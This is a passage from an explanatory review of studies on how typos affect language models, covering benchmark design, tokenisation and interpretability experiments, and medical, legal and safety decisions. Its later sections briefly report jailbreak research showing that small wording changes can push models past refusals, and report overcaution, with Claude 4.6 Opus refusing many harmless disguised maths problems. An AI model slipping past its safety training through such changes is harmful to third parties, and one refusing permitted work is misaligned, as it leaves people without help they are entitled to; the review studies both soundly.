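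Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models have already seen. Typos lowered scores there too, so memorisation alone can't explain the losses, but the losses were much smaller than on MMLU. GPT-4o mini fell 5.8 points, from 65.3% to 59.5%, at the 75% rate. That is almost exactly what it lost on MMLU between the 5% and 75% rates, after the initial drop at 5%. Llama lost 7.4 points in total on MMLU-CF, less than half of what it lost on MMLU at the 5% rate alone.

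Memory doesn't easily explain everything, though. Claude Opus 4.5 has presumably seen MMLU as well, and it lost only about 2% there when Romanou and colleagues put typos in half the words. The other possible explanation, suggested earlier, is a further difference between the clean and altered runs, such as the prompt layout or the scoring method. Suresh and colleagues list 0% among the typo rates they tested, which suggests that they treated the clean questions the same way, but such a difference is easy to miss.

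Under either explanation, the 7 points are a poor measure of how a few typos affect a model's understanding. The loss of about 6 points between 5% and 75% is more trustworthy, and suggests GPT-4o mini handles misspelt questions rather well.

### What a sound test would include

Liu and colleagues separate three things that evaluators should establish: that the tested inputs match the claim, that the altered prompts keep their task, and that the scoring supports the conclusion. Evidence for one doesn't settle the others. In practice, a good typo test would need roughly the following:

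1. New questions, or at least ones that models are unlikely to have memorised.
2. Typo rates that include ordinary typing, about 5% to 10% of words, with the unit stated. Higher rates are useful as stress tests if the report labels them as such.
3. Protection for numbers and for any word that the grading program looks for, plus a record of every altered word, so that others can check which errors did the harm.
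4. People who try to answer a sample of the altered questions without seeing the originals. If they can't, the model shouldn't lose marks either.
5. Clean questions that pass through the same software with the typo rate set to zero, and a harmless change such as added fillers for comparison.
6. Several runs of the clean questions, to show how many answers change without any typos, and at least several hundred questions.
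7. A count of flips in both directions, with answers that the program couldn't interpret reported separately. Someone should also read a sample of the graded answers from both the clean and the altered runs.

The fourth item is the most expensive, and it removes some of the cost advantage that makes typo tests attractive. The fifth and sixth need only computing time, and the last takes an afternoon of going through the logs.

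## Whether typo sensitivity shows brittle generalisation or a fault in text splitting

Damaged questions and faulty grading explain only part of the drop in scores caused by typos. In any one model, the rest could come from how the tokeniser splits misspelt words, from brittle generalisation, or from both. If brittle generalisation is a cause, a poor typo score might also predict failures on correctly spelt but unusual questions.

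### Fragments that draw attention

Zhu and colleagues argue in detail for the tokeniser explanation. In most layers of a language model, a calculation called attention assigns weights that set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The weights for each token add up to 1, so giving more weight to one earlier token leaves less for the others. Zhu and colleagues argue that the fragments of misspelt words take weight away from the words that matter, an effect they call attention diversion.

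With letters swapped in 30% of words, the altered tokens received 17% of the attention in Llama 3.1 8B and 53% in Qwen3.5 9B, often more than their share of the prompt. Harmless fillers such as "um" never received more than 2.5%. In one mathematics problem, typos from hitting neighbouring keys raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the fragments received 67% of the attention in four middle layers. Llama's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number copied from the problem.

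Extra attention to a misspelt word isn't necessarily a fault, because a person would also look twice at a word that is hard to read. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the attention that unusual tokens received, accuracy on school mathematics fell by up to 31 points, so that attention was evidently useful. The amount of attention that typos divert also doesn't match the harm they cause. In Llama, word fragments drew less attention in mathematics problems than in yes-or-no questions about a passage, yet typos did far more damage in mathematics.

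### Controls for prompt length

Typos make prompts slightly longer, and the extra length might be what harms performance. To rule this out, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B five versions of 500 school mathematics problems. One version had enough neutral words added to match the length of the versions with typos. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens as a share of the tokens in the clean prompt.

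| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| Neutral extra words | 62 | 1.0% | 66.2% |
| Neighbouring keys | 62 | 8.0% | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 7.9% | 68.2% |

The paper's argument rests on a 2-point difference between neutral words and neighbouring-key errors, or 10 problems in 500. Swapped letters fragmented the text just as much, but the model scored 2 points higher with them than with neutral words. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't fit.

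The results are also hard to reconcile with the paper's main tests, where the same model lost 18 points to neighbouring-key errors and 28 to swaps, compared with about 5 and 1 in this experiment. Whatever the reason for the difference, typos barely lowered the score here, so the experiment can't show much about why they usually do.

Zhu and colleagues therefore rely more on a statistical analysis of 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer, and multiplied them by 2.8 when the change in prompt length was held constant. But typo rates ranged from 5% to 30% across the cases, and the analysis didn't control for this. More typos produce more fragments and are also more likely to alter a number or an important word, so fragmentation would predict wrong answers even if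 the splitting itself did no harm.

A test that imitated scanning errors, which occur when a program misreads printed letters, complicates the theory further. In 100 mathematics problems, scanning errors in 20% of words caused about three times as much fragmentation as swaps in 10% of words. Llama 3.3 70B still solved 93% of the problems with scanning errors, compared with 79% with swaps and 95% on clean text. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation is necessary but not sufficient for harm, and that fragments do harm when they are unlike those in the model's training data.

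That explanation is plausible, but it involves more than the tokeniser. A model that handles familiar fragments and fails on unfamiliar ones generalises poorly, at least at the level of words. Swaps may also do more harm because they can turn one valid number into another, while a scanning error may turn a digit into a letter, leaving a visible sign of the error.

### Restoring attention, content or both

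A more ambitious experiment tried to repair the model's processing from the inside. Zhu and colleagues ran four models on 100 mathematics problems with swapped letters. They then copied in parts of the processing from the clean version of the same problem:

1. The attention weights, so that the model drew on the right places in the prompt but found misspelt content there.
2. The embeddings, which are the strings of numbers that represent the tokens. The content was then right, but the attention weights still came from the misspelt version.
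3. Both together.

They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

Recovery = (A_repaired − A_typos) ÷ (A_clean − A_typos)

A value of 100% means a return to the clean score, and a negative value means that the repair made things worse.

| Model | Loss from typos | Attention only | Content only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 points | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral 7B | 24 points | −25% | +25% | +54% |
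| Gemma 2 9B | 22 points | −59% | −27% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14 points | −164% | +21% | −50% |

For Llama, restoring both recovered about 24 of the 34 lost points, or 71%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos damage content and attention together, and that repairing one without the other doesn't work. Their evidence is that repairing both recovered more than the sum of the two separate recoveries. This difference, the interaction, was 71 − (−41 + 56) = 56 percentage points for Llama and was positive in all four models.

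Much of that interaction comes from the harm done by restoring attention alone. This repair forces the model to use attention weights calculated for a different text, which never happens in normal use and could lower accuracy by itself. Llama's results also fit a simpler explanation, that content matters most. Restoring content alone recovered 56% (95% confidence interval 24% to 88%), and the interval for restoring both was 41% to 103%. These intervals overlap so much that restoring attention as well may have added nothing. In Qwen, restoring both produced no detectable recovery.

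### What restored tokens can prove

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the fragments with the exact tokens of the correctly spelt words. Accuracy returned to the clean level in all four models. They infer that typos damage only the token sequence and leave the models' reasoning intact.

The inference fails, because restoring the tokens also restores the clean prompt. Zhu and colleagues concede that full recovery follows by construction, but they still treat it as a diagnosis. The pneumonia detector described earlier, which had learned to recognise hospitals, would presumably recover too if someone made scans from a new hospital look exactly like scans from an old one. Nobody would conclude that it had learned to recognise pneumonia. In terms of probability:

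P(recovery | tokeniser fault) = P(recovery | brittle generalisation) = 1

The recovery can't favour either explanation, because both predict it with certainty. It confirms that the models can solve these problems when the words are spelt correctly, but the clean scores had already established that, and a brittle model would also do well on clean text.

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change spelling and splitting independently. They can test misspelt words on a model whose tokeniser splits them the same way as correct ones, or they can cut correct words into as many pieces as the misspelt ones and compare the two.

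### Typos in a model that reads single characters

Suresh and colleagues took the first approach. They trained a small model, with 25 million parameters, whose tokens are single characters. Each typo kept the length of the word, so it couldn't change how the text was split. They trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos, so misspelt words were new to this model, unlike a commercial one.

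To see what typos did inside the model, they used sparse autoencoders. After each layer, the model holds 512 numbers for every token, and the individual numbers usually mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses them as a longer list of features, 4,096 in this case, most of which are zero for any given token. Researchers can often match a feature to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. The calculation has two steps:

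z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

Here x is the model's list of numbers, z is the list of features and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. W, b and D are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises the following quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them.

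Suresh and colleagues counted how many different features became active during a story. The count rose almost linearly with the typo rate. When every word contained a typo, the sixth of the model's eight layers used nearly 30% more features than on clean text. The splitting didn't change, so it can't be the cause of the increase.

They also combined the two signs of unfamiliar input, poor reconstruction and unusual features, into an energy score:

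F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) ÷ pᵢ)

The constant s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is how often feature i is active in that data. A feature that is active 1% of the time gets a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, while one that is active half the time gets a weight of zero, so rare features raise the score most. With typos in half the words, the average score was 568.7, compared with 527.9 for the same stories without typos. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text.

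The experiment makes a good case that typos can disturb a model without any help from the tokeniser. It is weaker evidence that the disturbance is harmful, or that it matters much in larger models:

- The autoencoder had also learned only from clean stories. Some of the extra features may reflect its own unfamiliarity with typos and not the model's.
- Text with many odd letter combinations is more varied, so it might activate more distinct features over a whole story even in a model that reads it well.
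- Suresh and colleagues call the additional features spurious, but some could be part of working out which word the writer meant.
- Commercial models have met countless typos in training. The effect could be much smaller in them.

The same method also separated TinyStories from Shakespeare and modern poetry, so a high energy score is a sign of unfamiliar text, which a model may or may not handle correctly.

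Suresh and colleagues found extra active features in Llama 3.1 8B too, along with falling accuracy. But Llama's tokeniser does split misspelt words, so part of the increase in features may come from having more tokens.

Their link to jailbreaks should also be read cautiously. They picked the 100 features most strongly associated with successful jailbreaks of Llama, then found that successful attempts activated 10.2 of these on average and failed ones 5.3. Choosing the features this way almost guaranteed a difference in that direction. Successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall, which is better evidence, but two inputs can each activate many features without activating the same ones.

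### Neurons that respond to misspelt words

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, comparing misspelt words with correctly spelt words split into the same number of pieces. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". They kept only the definitions that a model got right on clean text, and made two altered versions of each. One had typos in the most important words, for example changing "young" to "youneg", which the tokeniser splits into "you" and "neg". The other kept the correct spelling but split "young" into "y" and "oung".

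They then looked for neurons that were more active with typos than with either of the other versions. A neuron is a single value inside a layer that rises or falls with the input. Each neuron's score was its average activity *s* with typos, minus the higher of its two other averages:

Δ = s_typo − max(s_clean, s_split)

A few neurons scored far above the rest, and Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". Their existence suggests that models respond to something about a typo besides the number of pieces. The control is imperfect because it matches only the number of pieces, not how unusual they are. For example, "neg" may be more unusual after "you" than "oung" is after "y".

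Switching off the typo neurons in Gemma 2 2B lowered its accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. But accuracy on clean definitions fell even more, from 100% to 84%. In the 27-billion-parameter version, both scores fell by 4 points. If these neurons only repaired typos, switching them off would have little effect on clean text, so they probably have a more general role, such as recognising word forms and using context.

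Tsuji and colleagues also looked for attention heads, the parallel attention calculations in each layer, that behave differently when the text contains typos. Most of the heads they found spread their attention more widely over the prompt instead of concentrating on particular tokens. In the two larger Gemma models, switching these heads off did less harm than switching off random ones, which gives little reason to think they are important for handling typos.

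Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't distinguish neurons that help to repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disrupted. Still, if models do recover misspelt words with the same mechanisms they use to understand context, a typo score would partly measure general language ability. That fits the diagnostic reading no better than it fits the criticism that typo robustness is just capability.

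### How models separate true from false

Haller and colleagues tested a broader claim, that models' knowledge itself depends on familiar wording. They gave ten open models true and false statements and recorded each model's internal numbers at the last token. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to classify the statements as true or false from those numbers. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On unaltered statements of simple facts, probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96.

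Next they altered the statements by making between one and five random character errors, adding stray punctuation, negating the sentence, rearranging it to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating it into French or Spanish. Because they trained and tested a new probe on each altered set, a low score must mean that the information about truth became weaker, or at least harder for a probe to find, and not merely that a probe trained on clean text failed on altered text.

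To compare such different changes, they measured how unlike the training text each set was, using perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the typical probability was about one in ten. For a model whose training data are public, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases rarer in those data, with a correlation of −0.69.

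The researchers then fitted a line to the probe scores against perplexity. A steeper negative slope means the probe's ability to separate true from false statements weakens faster. The table gives slopes for two sets of statements: simple facts, and MMLU questions combined with possible answers. The last column replaces the probe with the model's own judgement when it is asked whether the answer is correct.

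| Model | Simple facts, probe | MMLU, probe | MMLU, model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | +0.29 | +0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −1.66 | −1.46 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that the separation weakens regardless of the model, but the Gemma models are an exception. The Gemma slopes on MMLU are slightly positive and, given the uncertainty, indistinguishable from zero. A flat slope can mean that a model is robust, or that the probe never separated the statements well. The researchers left the smallest Llama out of their size comparison for the second reason.

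The effect of scale depends on the measure. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had by far the steepest slope with the probe, but its own judgements degraded less than those of the 8-billion-parameter version. The slopes may exaggerate the larger model's weakness, because if a bigger model predicts altered text better, its perplexity rises less, and the same fall in the probe's score produces a steeper slope.

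Changes that leave spelling alone are the most informative about whether the tokeniser is at fault. Yoda's word order misspells nothing, but it still weakened the separation in Llama 3.1 8B, and the effect grew with the rise in perplexity, as it did for typos. This suggests that unfamiliar text weakens the separation whether or not it contains misspellings. Translation fits this explanation less well, because it weakened the separation more than typos did without measurably raising perplexity. Either unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation or perplexity is a poor measure of it. Mistakes by the translation program may also have contributed.

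Some of the loss under typos might also arise because a random error, such as a changed date, can make a true statement false. The probe would then be marked wrong for correctly classifying the statement as false. The study is still better evidence for a general weakness than the count of extra features, because it compares several kinds of change on one scale. The separation also weakened about as fast for questions that Llama had answered correctly in the ordinary benchmark as for the full set. Answering a clean question correctly therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's grasp of the fact will survive a change of wording.

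### Whether a typo score predicts other weaknesses

The diagnostic reading also requires that models with poor typo scores handle other changes worse. The results that Romanou and colleagues published for Brittlebench allow a rough test of this, because they measured eight models on the word-level changes described earlier and on three other groups of changes:

- **Padding**, which puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt.
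- **Added context**, such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
- **Paraphrases** written by GPT-4o.

For each group, they report every model's largest average drop. They don't report correlations between the groups, so the figures below are a new calculation from their averages. The formula for the Spearman correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For word-level changes and padding, the squared differences add up to 60, so ρ = 1 − 360/504, or about 0.29. The word-level group includes changes other than typos, so the last column repeats the calculation with typos alone.

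| Compared with | Word-level changes | Typos alone |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Added context | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrases | 0.38 | 0.46 |

All six correlations are positive, as the diagnostic reading predicts, but eight models are very little evidence. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.29 runs from −0.5 to +0.8. GPT-5 had the second-largest word-level drop and the smallest drop from padding, and excluding it alone raises that correlation to 0.68.

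Adding models doesn't strengthen the case for the diagnostic reading. Romanou and colleagues tested three more small models and reported results for all eleven on three benchmarks. In these results, the effects of word-level changes have a correlation of −0.67 with the effects of padding and −0.04 with those of added context. Mistral and Gemma lost little to word-level changes and a great deal to padding, perhaps because their scores on these difficult questions were already low and had little room to fall, while padding interfered with how they gave their answers. The −0.67 therefore probably doesn't mean that typo robustness makes models worse at handling quotation marks, but the change of sign does show how much these correlations depend on which models and benchmarks are included.

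A convincing study would need many more models, about 85 for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. The 53 models that Desai and colleagues compared would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.38 with the same probability. The study would also have to control for general capability and look at failures more serious than a misplaced quotation mark.

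## Whether typos change decisions that can harm people

The direct reading depends only on whether typos themselves lead to harm, not on whether typo scores predict other weaknesses. A typo harms someone if it changes the advice, the new advice is worse, the person follows it, and following it hurts them. Researchers have measured the first two steps on test cases. The medical and legal studies didn't follow anyone who acted on the answers, so they can't show how much harm typos cause.

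### Advice to stay at home

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct medical evidence in *The Medium is the Message*. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each message in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces, a different gender and a more emotional tone. They asked four models for advice: GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med.

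Their program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions. That is a little more than the 2.3% of characters that the average phone typist gets wrong, but the errors were random. In one example, "past few days" became "pastV feWw days", which few people would type by accident.

The smaller Llama model then extracted three decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, a referral or some other resource. The researchers also asked the unaltered questions repeatedly and subtracted the changes that occurred by chance. The table shows the remaining changes, in percentage points, for the decision about managing at home.

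| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Changed to "manage at home" when clinicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Emotional language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as most other alterations did, but they hardly increased advice to stay at home. If the first two columns count the same cases, about six of the seven extra points were changes towards more care. More care can waste money and cause worry, but it is less likely to leave an illness untreated. The study's headline result, that the alterations raised advice to self-manage by about 5 points on average, therefore describes the effect of typos poorly.

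The last column matters most for the direct reading. Typos produced about 18 extra cases per 1,000 in which a model told someone to manage at home although clinicians thought otherwise, with a margin of error from about 2 to 34. This figure can exceed the one beside it because the researchers had reliable clinicians' answers for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions. Typos also made models 1.9 points less likely to recommend seeing a clinician, but the increase in wrong advice of that kind was too small to distinguish from chance.

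Estimating injuries from the 18 wrong answers requires two figures that the study doesn't provide: the share of people who would follow the advice and the share of those who would be harmed. If half followed it and one in twenty of those came to harm, typos would injure 18 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45 people per 1,000. At that rate, a service with millions of users could hurt a lot of people. But both assumptions are invented, and the result could easily be ten times lower if people were more cautious or their complaints were milder.

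Subtracting the changes that happen by chance makes a big difference in this kind of study. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked the same question about a treatment twice. The two answers agreed on what the evidence showed only 76.2% of the time. When one question asked whether the treatment worked and the other whether it didn't, agreement fell to 72.0%. Without the repeated question, a reader could have attributed all 28 points of disagreement to the wording, which accounted for only about 4.

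### Diagnoses and other medical tasks

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, most of them from US medical licensing exam questions. Models received each case as a written description, a short exchange with a simulated patient, a longer conversation or a summary of that conversation. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5% to 7.5%, depending on the format.

Those losses look more serious than the ones for home care, but the other alterations had nearly the same effect. Averaged over the four formats, typos lowered scores by 7.1%, writing everything in lower case by 7.0%, and replacing full stops with exclamation marks by 6.3%. Exclamation marks are unlikely to harm a diagnosis almost as much as misspelt symptoms do. Something else that differed between the clean and altered runs may have lowered all the scores, as may have happened in the tests of GPT-4o mini described earlier.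 If that other difference explains the whole exclamation-mark loss, typos themselves lowered scores by less than 1%.

The tested models are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Better models may well misread fewer symptoms, but the answers that Yun and colleagues collected from newer models are still inconsistent.

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, found less cause for concern. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical language model, with typos at three levels. Across 24 combinations of model, task and level, typos improved performance in 4, lowered it by less than 5% in 11 and lowered it by 5% or more in 9. Performance never fell by half or more. The typos were severe, because the program that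 made them changed 20% to 50% of the letters in each word it chose.

This is reassuring about the models' ability to read, but it is little evidence about harmful decisions, because none of the tasks required the model to decide what a patient should do. The tasks were judging the emotion in tweets, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease and answering questions about medical notes. Joshi and colleagues also call a drop of less than 5% "stable", which is reasonable for sorting abstracts but lenient for emergency advice.

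One of their examples shows that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. A model had to classify an abstract about gallbladder cancer, for which the answer key gave "digestive system disease". The model chose "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, and was marked wrong. When the researchers misspelt words such as "carcinoma", it chose the expected category, so the typos counted as an improvement. The model did better because it had overlooked the word "cancer", which a doctor would not want.

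Leaving words out did more damage than misspelling them. Performance at least halved in four of the 24 combinations, and missing words caused all four. People who are ill, tired or embarrassed may leave out details as well as mistype them, and it is harder to recover a symptom that is missing than one that is misspelt.

### Whether clinicians are steadier

A model's sensitivity to wording would be less troubling if doctors were equally sensitive. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors and models on 800 versions of medical cases, using 7,200 decisions from people and 28,800 from four models. The versions varied the patient's gender, the style of the message and its format, such as a conversation or an AI-written summary. They did not include typos, so the study gives only indirect evidence on spelling.

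The "clinicians" were 36 medical students. According to the study, changes of gender and style affected the students' decisions less than the models'. The measure behind this comparison is mutual information, which shows how much a decision on the original case reveals about the decision on the altered one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) log₂[P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) P(b))]

Here *a* and *b* are the yes-or-no decisions on the original and altered versions, and the score is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. The problem is that the score also depends on how often someone answers yes. Suppose a student recommends home care in 40% of cases and changes the answer in 20% of all cases, half in each direction. The student scores 0.26 bits. A model that recommends home care in only 2% of cases and never changes its answer scores 0.14 bits, the highest score possible at that rate.

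The models in the study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so they could score lower than the students on both questions while being more consistent. The finding may still be right, but a direct count of changed decisions would be better evidence for it.

MedPerturb compares how students and models respond to changes of format, and the students were less stable. They recommended managing at home over 30% more with AI-written summaries than with the original descriptions, while the models' recommendations barely changed on average. No student saw two versions of the same case, so some of this difference comes from variation between students, who agreed with each other only moderately. Still, people's decisions clearly depend on presentation too. It is unknown whether a few typos would affect them, but a large effect seems unlikely because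 people read misspelt words easily.

### People without lawyers

Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, but people then use them for quite different tasks. Lou and Shin (2026) make a similar argument about law in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. Legal benchmarks use questions that experts have organized, whereas someone facing eviction may write a long, angry story that leaves out the crucial date. They note that about three-quarters of the roughly twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer.

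The experiment was much narrower. It used 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exams, with a typo in every second, third or fourth word. Three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, generally became less accurate, though more typos didn't always lower their scores. The models' ranking also changed. GPT-4.1 nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", even though the prompt asked for only a choice.

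Even the mildest setting, with errors in a quarter of the words, has far more errors than ordinary phone typing. Some of the errors changed the text's meaning. In the published sample, a valuation made "on demand" became one made "no demand", and "not" became "nt" in an instruction to select the statements that do not apply. With 100 questions, a 5-point drop means five fewer correct answers, which chance could explain. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it.

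Lou and Shin expect that better legal models may widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because lawyers can supply the tidy input that the models handle best. They add that people without legal training are less able to notice a wrong answer. Both claims are plausible, but the harm is still a prediction, because the experiment included no litigants, real disputes or court outcomes.

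AI has done real damage in such cases, mainly through filings that cite judgments the models made up. Lou and Shin give no evidence that typos caused any of these errors. Typos are probably one of the smaller problems for people who represent themselves. In a survey the paper cites, US judges and court clerks complained about missing information, important facts buried in confusing stories, and documents that were hard to read.

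### Refusing dangerous requests

Typos could also affect whether a model refuses a request for something dangerous. The person harmed by such a request is usually someone other than the user. Zinjad and colleagues found that small changes to harmful requests could shift the responses of several open models toward or away from refusal. They conclude that current safety training is fragile and depends on context.

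Typos can make some decisions more dangerous and others safer, leaving the overall risk almost unchanged. For accidental typos, the net change in risk is the better measure of danger, because the people typing don't choose their errors. An attacker can exploit any change that makes a decision more dangerous, but that is a security problem.

Refusals also vary when the request stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examines how the random numbers used to generate an answer and the temperature setting affect whether a model refuses a prompt. It describes borderline prompts that a model refuses on some runs but not others. A study of typos and refusals therefore needs repeated runs of the original request, as the medical study did.

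*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, using five wordings of each request. Averaged over the models, all five responses were safe in 53% of cases, all five were unsafe in 21%, and the responses were mixed in 25%. Rewording a request can shift its apparent purpose more than a typo would.

Some of the mixed results may be due to chance rather than wording. If a model randomly gives an unsafe answer to a request one time in ten, there is about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵) that five attempts will include both safe and unsafe answers. So mixed responses in a quarter of cases aren't surprising, even for a model that ignores wording completely. The 21% of cases that were always unsafe are arguably the greater concern, since greater consistency wouldn't improve those responses.

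### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also fail people by refusing when it should answer. Someone who can't spell the name of a medicine may urgently need to know whether it is safe to take with alcohol. If the model refuses because the misspelling makes the message look suspicious, that person could go without help.

The clearest recent example of refusals caused by odd-looking text involves much heavier distortion than typos. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from the AIME mathematics competition using 13 methods that rearrange or disguise the text. Each prompt explained how to recover the original problem, which the researchers say a person could do with pen and paper. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of these harmless prompts, while the other frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled them well.

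One possible reason is that people also disguise text to get dangerous requests past a model's safety training, so a cautious model may treat any disguise as a warning sign. The result shows that strange text alone can trigger a refusal in a strong model. It gives no reason to think that an ordinary typo such as "captial" would, because typos don't look like disguised text.

Golikov and colleagues count a response as successful only if it contains the right final answer, so refusing a problem lowers accuracy as much as getting it wrong. A developer who saw only the robustness score might try to improve the model's reasoning when the fault lay in its safety training. For a person who needs help, a refusal at least makes it obvious that they have to look elsewhere, while a confident wrong answer doesn't.

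### Who bears the cost

The unequal service described earlier would matter most in medicine. But Gourabathina and colleagues tested only one typo rate, so we can't tell from their results whether people who make more errors get worse advice. Researchers have mostly studied the groups most at risk by imitating their writing.

| Group | Nearest evidence | Who or what produced the altered text |
|---|---|---|
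| Second-language writers | The Harvard study of grammar and typos; the medical tests with typos and extra spaces | Programs |
| People with dyslexia | Translation instructions with errors typical of weak spellers | A program |
| People in distress | Medical messages with uncertain or emotional language | Llama 3 8B |
| People without lawyers | Exam questions with typos | A program |

Gourabathina and colleagues use typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English and patients who are less comfortable with technology. These errors may be quite unlike the ones second-language writers make. Someone who learned English as an adult may spell perfectly but choose the wrong word, or may write in their first language instead. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, the Qwen models lost about three times as much of their score to typos in Bengali as in English. People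 who write in Bengali may therefore be worse off than those who write imperfect English, at least with small models.

The evidence for people with dyslexia is even weaker. The translation study didn't test advice, and none of the medical, legal or refusal studies tested messages from dyslexic writers. A writer with dyslexia may repeat the same error throughout a message, which could make the message easier for a model to interpret because the error is consistent, or harder because the correct version never appears.

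For people in distress, tone may matter more than spelling. Emotional language had the largest effect in the medical study, raising wrong advice to manage at home by 5.9 points, more than three times the effect of typos. A language model had added the emotional phrases, such as "Oh god, I've developed a rash". A frightened person might write differently, with short sentences, missing details and several typos. The study tested each change separately, so its results don't cover messages that combine them.

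Women may also get worse advice than men when a message is untidy. When the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors in treatment recommendations for female patients than for male ones. This test used spaces rather than typos, but it shows that an average over all patients can hide a difference between groups.

Studies with real users would avoid most of these problems of imitation. Yun and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues, which found that models did worse on medical tasks when members of the public used them than on benchmarks, probably because people asked vague or incomplete questions, which a spelling corrector would not fix.

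## Whether the weakness can be patched, and what a patch shows

Simple repairs for the weakness to typos have mostly failed on small models. Critics of typo tests argue that developers can raise a typo score without making the model generalise better, but most of the evidence on whether a patch helps with anything besides typos is indirect.

### Correcting the text first

The obvious patch is to correct the spelling before the model reads the prompt, and Sperduti and Moreo say that many industrial systems already do this. Zhu and colleagues tried three patches with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, with errors in one word in ten. A spelling checker corrected the prompt in the first, the prompt warned the model about typos in the second, and the model corrected the text itself in the third, called self-repair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, calculated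 from the published recovery rates.

| Repair | BoolQ, neighbouring keys | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, neighbouring keys | GSM8K, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Typos, no repair | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| Spelling checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Warning | 58 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| Self-repair | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |

At best, the spelling checker produced three more correct answers in 100, which the paper describes as recovering 30% of the lost accuracy. At worst, it produced four fewer, so it may have had no real effect. The warning lowered accuracy in all four cases.

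Self-repair helped with one kind of typo in mathematics but reduced the score on BoolQ to 13%. Zhu and colleagues say the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. That can't be the whole explanation, because BoolQ answers are yes or no, and a model that never saw the passage would still get about half of them right. More likely, most replies contained no answer the grading program could recognise, perhaps because the model returned the corrected passage and stopped. Self-repair can work, since GPT-3.5 gained about 3 points in the older experiment described above by correcting questions before answering them.

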